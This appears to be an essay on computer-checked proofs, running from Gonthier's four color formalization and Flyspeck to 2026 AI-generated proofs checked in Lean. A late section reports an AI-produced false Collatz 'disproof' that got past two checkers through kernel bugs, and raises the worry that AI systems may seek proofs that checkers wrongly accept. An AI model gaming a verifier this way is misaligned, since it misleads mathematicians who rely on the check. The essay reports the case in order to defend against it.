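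For a while, Gonthier's main result was a theorem about these permutations. To be sure that it really was the four color theorem, a reader would have had to work through about 5,000 lines of difficult combinatorics. So he added a last step that derives the theorem for ordinary maps in the plane. The formal statement is now that every simple map can be colored with four colors. To understand it, a reader needs about 40 lines that define maps and neighboring regions, and about 100 lines on the real numbers. Nobody has to review the other 60,000 or so lines for correctness.

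Those few lines need careful reading, because Coq checks only that the proof establishes the statement. For example, the definition of a simple map has to require each region to be in one piece, since maps with scattered regions can need more than four colors. Without this requirement, the statement would be false and could not be proved. A definition that is too strict is more dangerous, because if it accidentally excluded every map, the theorem would be trivially true and Coq would accept it.

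Anyone who accepts Gonthier's proof still has to trust three things:

- The formal statement, which people have to compare with the theorem they had in mind.
- Coq's kernel and the logic behind it. The rest of Coq only prepares candidate proofs and submits them to the kernel, so a bug elsewhere can't get a false step accepted.
- The processor, the operating system and the compiler used to build Coq.

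Gonthier trusts the software and hardware because none of it is specific to the four color theorem. People use it for many other jobs, where errors would probably have come to light. Coq can also save a record of the logical steps for another program to check, though that program would have to redo the calculations. The proof is no more surveyable than before, but readers no longer have to trust programs written only for this theorem, as they did with the 1997 proof.

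### The Kepler conjecture and Flyspeck

Gonthier formalized a proof that mathematicians already accepted, but Thomas Hales turned to proof assistants because referees could not finish checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74 percent of space. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced their proof in 1998.

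Their proof resembles the four color proof. They assumed a counterexample existed, showed that a ball and its neighbors must then form one of a finite list of patterns, and used a computer to rule out each pattern. The 1997 four color programs used only whole numbers, but these patterns involve distances and angles, so their programs also had to prove many inequalities between real numbers, where rounding errors can matter.

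The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* says they reported in 2003 that they were "99% certain" it was sound but could not verify all the computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review went on for years until the referees "became exhausted and quit." The *Annals* published the proof in 2005, after considering and dropping a caveat, and the full version appeared in another journal in 2006. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy that referees of such papers might not check the computer part line by line but would examine the authors' precautions against errors.

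By then Hales had decided to bypass the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which he expected to take 20 years. The team finished on August 10, 2014, with about half a million lines of code and an estimated 20 work-years of effort. (In 2026 the AI model Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).)

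*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a proof divided between two proof assistants. The team did most of the work in HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle to classify the graphs that could describe a counterexample. In the final version, they went through about two billion graphs to confirm a list of 18,762. A search of this size is practical in Isabelle because it can turn a formula into an ordinary program, run it and accept the result as a theorem, which HOL Light's kernel does not allow.

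The team had no working tool for moving the Isabelle result into HOL Light, so they translated its statement by hand and used it there as an assumption. Hales calls this "the weakest link" in the project. The translation involved no mathematical reasoning, but a mistake in it might mean that the two parts of the proof didn't fit together, and neither kernel would detect it.

The main part of the proof takes about five hours to check on a 2 GHz processor, and the graph classification and another set of calculations take less than a day each. The inequalities took much longer, about 5,000 processor-hours, because HOL Light proves the result of every arithmetic operation as a theorem. The team split them into more than 23,000 pieces. A second run at Radboud University in October 2014 gave identical results. Mark Adams also replayed the main part in a different proof assistant, HOL Zero, as a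 guard against a bug in HOL Light's kernel.

During the project the team corrected hundreds of small errors in the proof. As in the four color case, the worst known error was in the text that people wrote. It was in the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the original text, and years of refereeing had not caught it. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* lists errata. The team also found a bug in the program that had originally listed the graphs. The 1998 calculation never ran the faulty code, so its output was correct, but the bug caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs.

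Flyspeck verified a revised version of the 1998 proof. Hales rewrote much of the mathematics during the project, using a better method of dividing up space that Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007. The team therefore does not claim that the original text and programs are free of errors. Similarly, Gonthier's formalization of a version of the 1997 proof gives excellent reason to believe the four color theorem, but it does not show that Appel and Haken's argument has no gaps.

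The team also tried to make the formal statement easy to check. It limits how many balls of radius 1 in a packing can have their centers inside a large sphere of radius r, without mentioning density. The limit is πr³/√18 + cr², where c is a constant that can depend on the packing. As r grows, the second term becomes negligible next to the first, which leaves Kepler's bound. The team proved some basic facts about the terms in the statement, such as π and the square root, as evidence that they are defined as readers expect.

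Adams described how to audit a formal proof like this one. The auditor runs the scripts, compares the definitions with their usual meaning, checks that nobody has added axioms, and examines the proof assistant itself. He argued that the auditor "must assume malicious intent", since someone might exploit a flaw to finish a project on time. Formal proof did not make journal review quick. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017) was submitted in November 2014 and accepted in December 2016. An anonymous referee reran every part of the verification.

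### The 2026 proof

People still prove the four color theorem with programs that no proof assistant has checked. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi, Thorup and colleagues), posted in March 2026, gives a new proof with 8,202 configurations. Earlier proofs had shown only that every triangulation contains at least one reducible configuration or a short cycle that serves the same purpose. The new proof shows that the number of these grows in proportion to the size of the triangulation, even counting only those that don't touch each other.

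This makes coloring much faster, because each round can remove a fixed fraction of the graph instead of a few vertices. The total time is proportional to n log n. The same team's follow-up paper at the end of October, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026), reduced it to n, which is the best possible.

Handling many configurations at once creates a new problem, since a swap that helps one can change the colors around another. The team therefore used only D-reducible configurations, for which swaps can repair any coloring of the ring. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) had already proved the four color theorem by computer using only such configurations.

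Computers do even more in the 2026 proof than in the 1997 one. Besides testing the configurations, they cover more than 2^100 possible neighborhoods, which the program sorts into groups and handles together. All the checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. The team published its C++ code with a more readable outline of each algorithm, so readers can check the algorithm first and then whether the code follows it. Carsten Thomassen, one of the team's six members, told Quanta that he would still like a proof without a computer.

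The team has not produced a formal proof. It says that a proof assistant would need an accepted formal description of C++ and its libraries, and that the computation is much bigger than Gonthier's. The first reason is not decisive, because Gonthier didn't formalize the 1997 programs but wrote new ones in Coq's own language and proved those correct. The size of the computation is a more serious obstacle. Coq originally needed three days to check Gonthier's proof, while the 1997 programs had needed three hours on machines ten years older. With a similar slowdown, the 2026 checks would take days or weeks on the same 256 cores. That is a lot of computation, but Flyspeck also needed thousands of processor-hours.

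For now, Gonthier's worry about programmer error applies to the 2026 proof, and readers have to inspect or trust code the team wrote only for this proof. The team also asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to check the proof and the code, but noted that this is "no guarantee of correctness." Unlike Coq's kernel, Gemini could miss the same mistakes as a human reader.

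## AI-generated proofs compared with the 1976 proof

In March 2026 *New Scientist* ran an editorial arguing that mathematicians learned to accept computer proofs once they could check them, and can accept AI proofs in the same way. (The editorial's figure of 60,000 lines of code for the 1976 proof seems to belong to Gonthier's formal proof of 2005, which is about that long.)

Doubts about whether Appel and Haken's proof was correct faded as better checks arrived, the last being Gonthier's formal proof, even though machines still did the calculations. If good checking was enough then, an AI proof that passes an equally good check deserves the same trust. AI proofs may even have an advantage, because an AI system can supply a formal proof at the outset, whereas the four color theorem had none until 29 years after the original proof.

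The history is slightly more complicated, because mathematicians accepted the 1997 proof eight years before Gonthier finished his formal verification. The argument also depends on how an AI proof is checked, and the kinds of checks varied a lot in 2026.

### Two results that people could check themselves

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to calculate a new point's coordinates from an old point's. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample from Anthropic's AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

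Checking such a counterexample means confirming that the determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Because the calculation is short, trusting it doesn't require the four color precedent. Critics objected to Appel and Haken's calculation because it was too long to repeat.

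In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. They could read all of it, whereas the referees in 1976 could not read all of the computer's work. Readers can still miss errors, as they did with Kempe's proof, but mathematicians take the same risk with each other's papers.

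### A proof released without a paper

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published only code for the proof assistant Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users have built since 2017, has about 2.5 million lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

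The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point of the curve. A polynomial of limited degree can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points on the curve. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being "zero many times over." Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating this property through a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. He guided the work for months but has written that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

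Alpöge first said that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long and that it would be inappropriate to post it. A few days later he admitted that the number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which is still about eighty times as long as Appel and Haken's 1989 book.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids came first. A proof about the Navier-Stokes equations came second because its strategy was clear but the paper needed more work. Alpöge's proof came last.

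In 1976, readers understood Appel and Haken's plan but had to trust that the calculations were right. Readers of Alpöge's proof soon had excellent reason to believe every step, though nobody could explain the plan from beginning to end.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had written a blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about what such a claim is worth when AI has written the code. He gave four questions to ask first:

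1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four by the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Buzzard illustrates the first question with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the Lean version false. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to get right because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The hypothesis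 has always excluded the negative even numbers, which are called the "trivial" zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1 too. Alpöge and Claude did not write the statement they had to prove, which removes one way of cheating.

The code can be hard to compile simply because it is so large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library, and all got the same export file, a raw record of the proof that other programs can check.

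The third question is there because a changed definition somewhere in a large library could leave the last theorem with the right name but the wrong meaning. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools found that this file matched Alpöge's theorem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who kept a public log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also found that the library's copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

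To answer the fourth question, people ran several checkers on the export file, some of them written by different programmers in different languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent. In Sutherland's log, con-leche checked the whole export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

The joint statement may have been slightly early in listing Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier reports that the kernel's run on the export had no verdict on the morning of November 22, though the kernel had by then accepted all 175,187 files separately. The timing matters little now, because a later version of the proof has also been checked. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent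 of the original length and not much longer than Gonthier's proof of the four color theorem. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels, including the official one, accepted it.

The communities' joint statement certifies the Riemann hypothesis but does not mention the generalized version that Alpöge also announced, which concerns Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The generalized version is among the five main theorems in the Lean code, and Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks on all five, so Alpöge and Claude have proved it too. Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, which the code does not prove.

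Some indirect evidence also suggests that the formal statement is right. Volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but can be stated without the zeta function, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function would probably have broken the derivation.

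### What has changed since 1976

The most obvious difference is that Claude found much of the argument in the Riemann proof, while Appel and Haken's computer mainly checked cases. This difference matters less than one might expect. Appel and Haken needed to understand their proof partly because they had to repair it when people found mistakes, but a formal proof that has passed Buzzard's tests has no gaps for its author to fill. Duede and Davey had already argued in 2024 that a checker we understand can justify a proof from an AI system we don't understand.

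The reply is weaker for AI proofs that people have to read. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the results came from a single prompt. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. When a reader finds a gap in a paper like this, there may be no person who has thought through the argument and can fill it.

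A second worry is that people may train or instruct an AI system to produce whatever a checker accepts. Any bug in Appel and Haken's program would have been an accident, so it was reassuring that the referees got the same results with different programs. Agreement between two programs is less reassuring if an AI system is searching for proofs that both wrongly accept.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one expression, and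 nanoda inspected it but missed the error. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date, because it took two bugs to get past both. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) is less impressed, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

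The better reply is to prove that the checker is correct, as Gonthier did with his reducibility program. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote the checker con-leche and its correctness proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the correctness proof. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be accepted this way only if a false proof about con-leche had been accepted first and the other checkers had also missed the error. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against compiler bugs.

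In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner calls the idea of AI agents secretly exploiting kernel bugs theoretical, and has not seen an agent try it unless asked.

Wrong formal statements seem to me a more common danger than kernel bugs. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In that case, the Lean proof can establish the theorem without verifying the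 paper's argument.

Some statements are also much harder to inspect than the Riemann hypothesis. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Understanding its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He says the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence that the statement is true, but weaker evidence that it correctly expresses the classification theorem, because a mistaken definition can make a theorem easier to prove.

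The number of AI-generated proofs makes checking them harder. Nobody seems to have finished checking even the original hand argument for the four color theorem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers in a day, but that seems unlikely to happen for each of 722 papers. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be much of a bottleneck. Programs can do most of the checking, but people still have to read the statements, and they can only read so fast. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are sympathetic to formalizing the whole subject but think that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

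### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede accept that AI is answering important questions, but they think mathematicians want more from a proof than answers. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Until recently, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and use them elsewhere. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since each of them could in principle check it alone.

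Duede also co-wrote the 2024 paper on what we can know from a checker. The two positions are compatible, because one can know that a theorem is true without having the kind of proof that De Toffoli and Duede value. Their complaint is close to Thurston's about the four color theorem, but they go further by including understanding in the definition of proof. Read strictly, their definition would have the awkward consequence that the four color theorem is at best partly proved after fifty years, because nobody can follow the reducibility calculations of 1976 either.

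The opposing view is that the certificate settles whether the theorem is true, and people can work out the explanation afterward. The joint statement roughly agrees, expressing "full confidence" in the proof and looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, also expects the proof to stand, but thinks distilling its ideas will take years.

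That work has started. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, with help from three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves a crucial bound unproved. For now, the complete argument exists only in Lean.

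A computer proof may not always lead to an explanation. Fifty years after the four color theorem was proved, nobody has found a proof that avoids the computer. An explanation seems more likely for the Riemann proof, because it became more than 200 times shorter within five days. Much of its length was evidently unnecessary, whereas the four color proof has stayed long because it has hundreds of cases.

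### Where there is no checker

The precedent is much weaker when nobody can write down a formal statement of the claim. Even within mathematics, writing one can take a lot of work. A recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean needed over 10,000 lines of new definitions. Outside mathematics, writing one may be impossible. Lean can check a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations blow up, but not how well those equations describe real water.

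The early history of the four color theorem is a limited guide to AI proofs that haven't been formalized. Mathematicians first accepted the theorem without a formal proof, but they could still put a precise question to a computer, whether a given configuration is reducible, and anyone could write another program to answer it. An AI system's argument in ordinary language usually can't be tested this way, so people have to read it or ask other AI systems to.

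AI systems can help check proofs. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. As Torres recounts, about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. An expert can check whether a reported problem is real, but a report of no problems would have been much weaker evidence that all 940 pages were correct.
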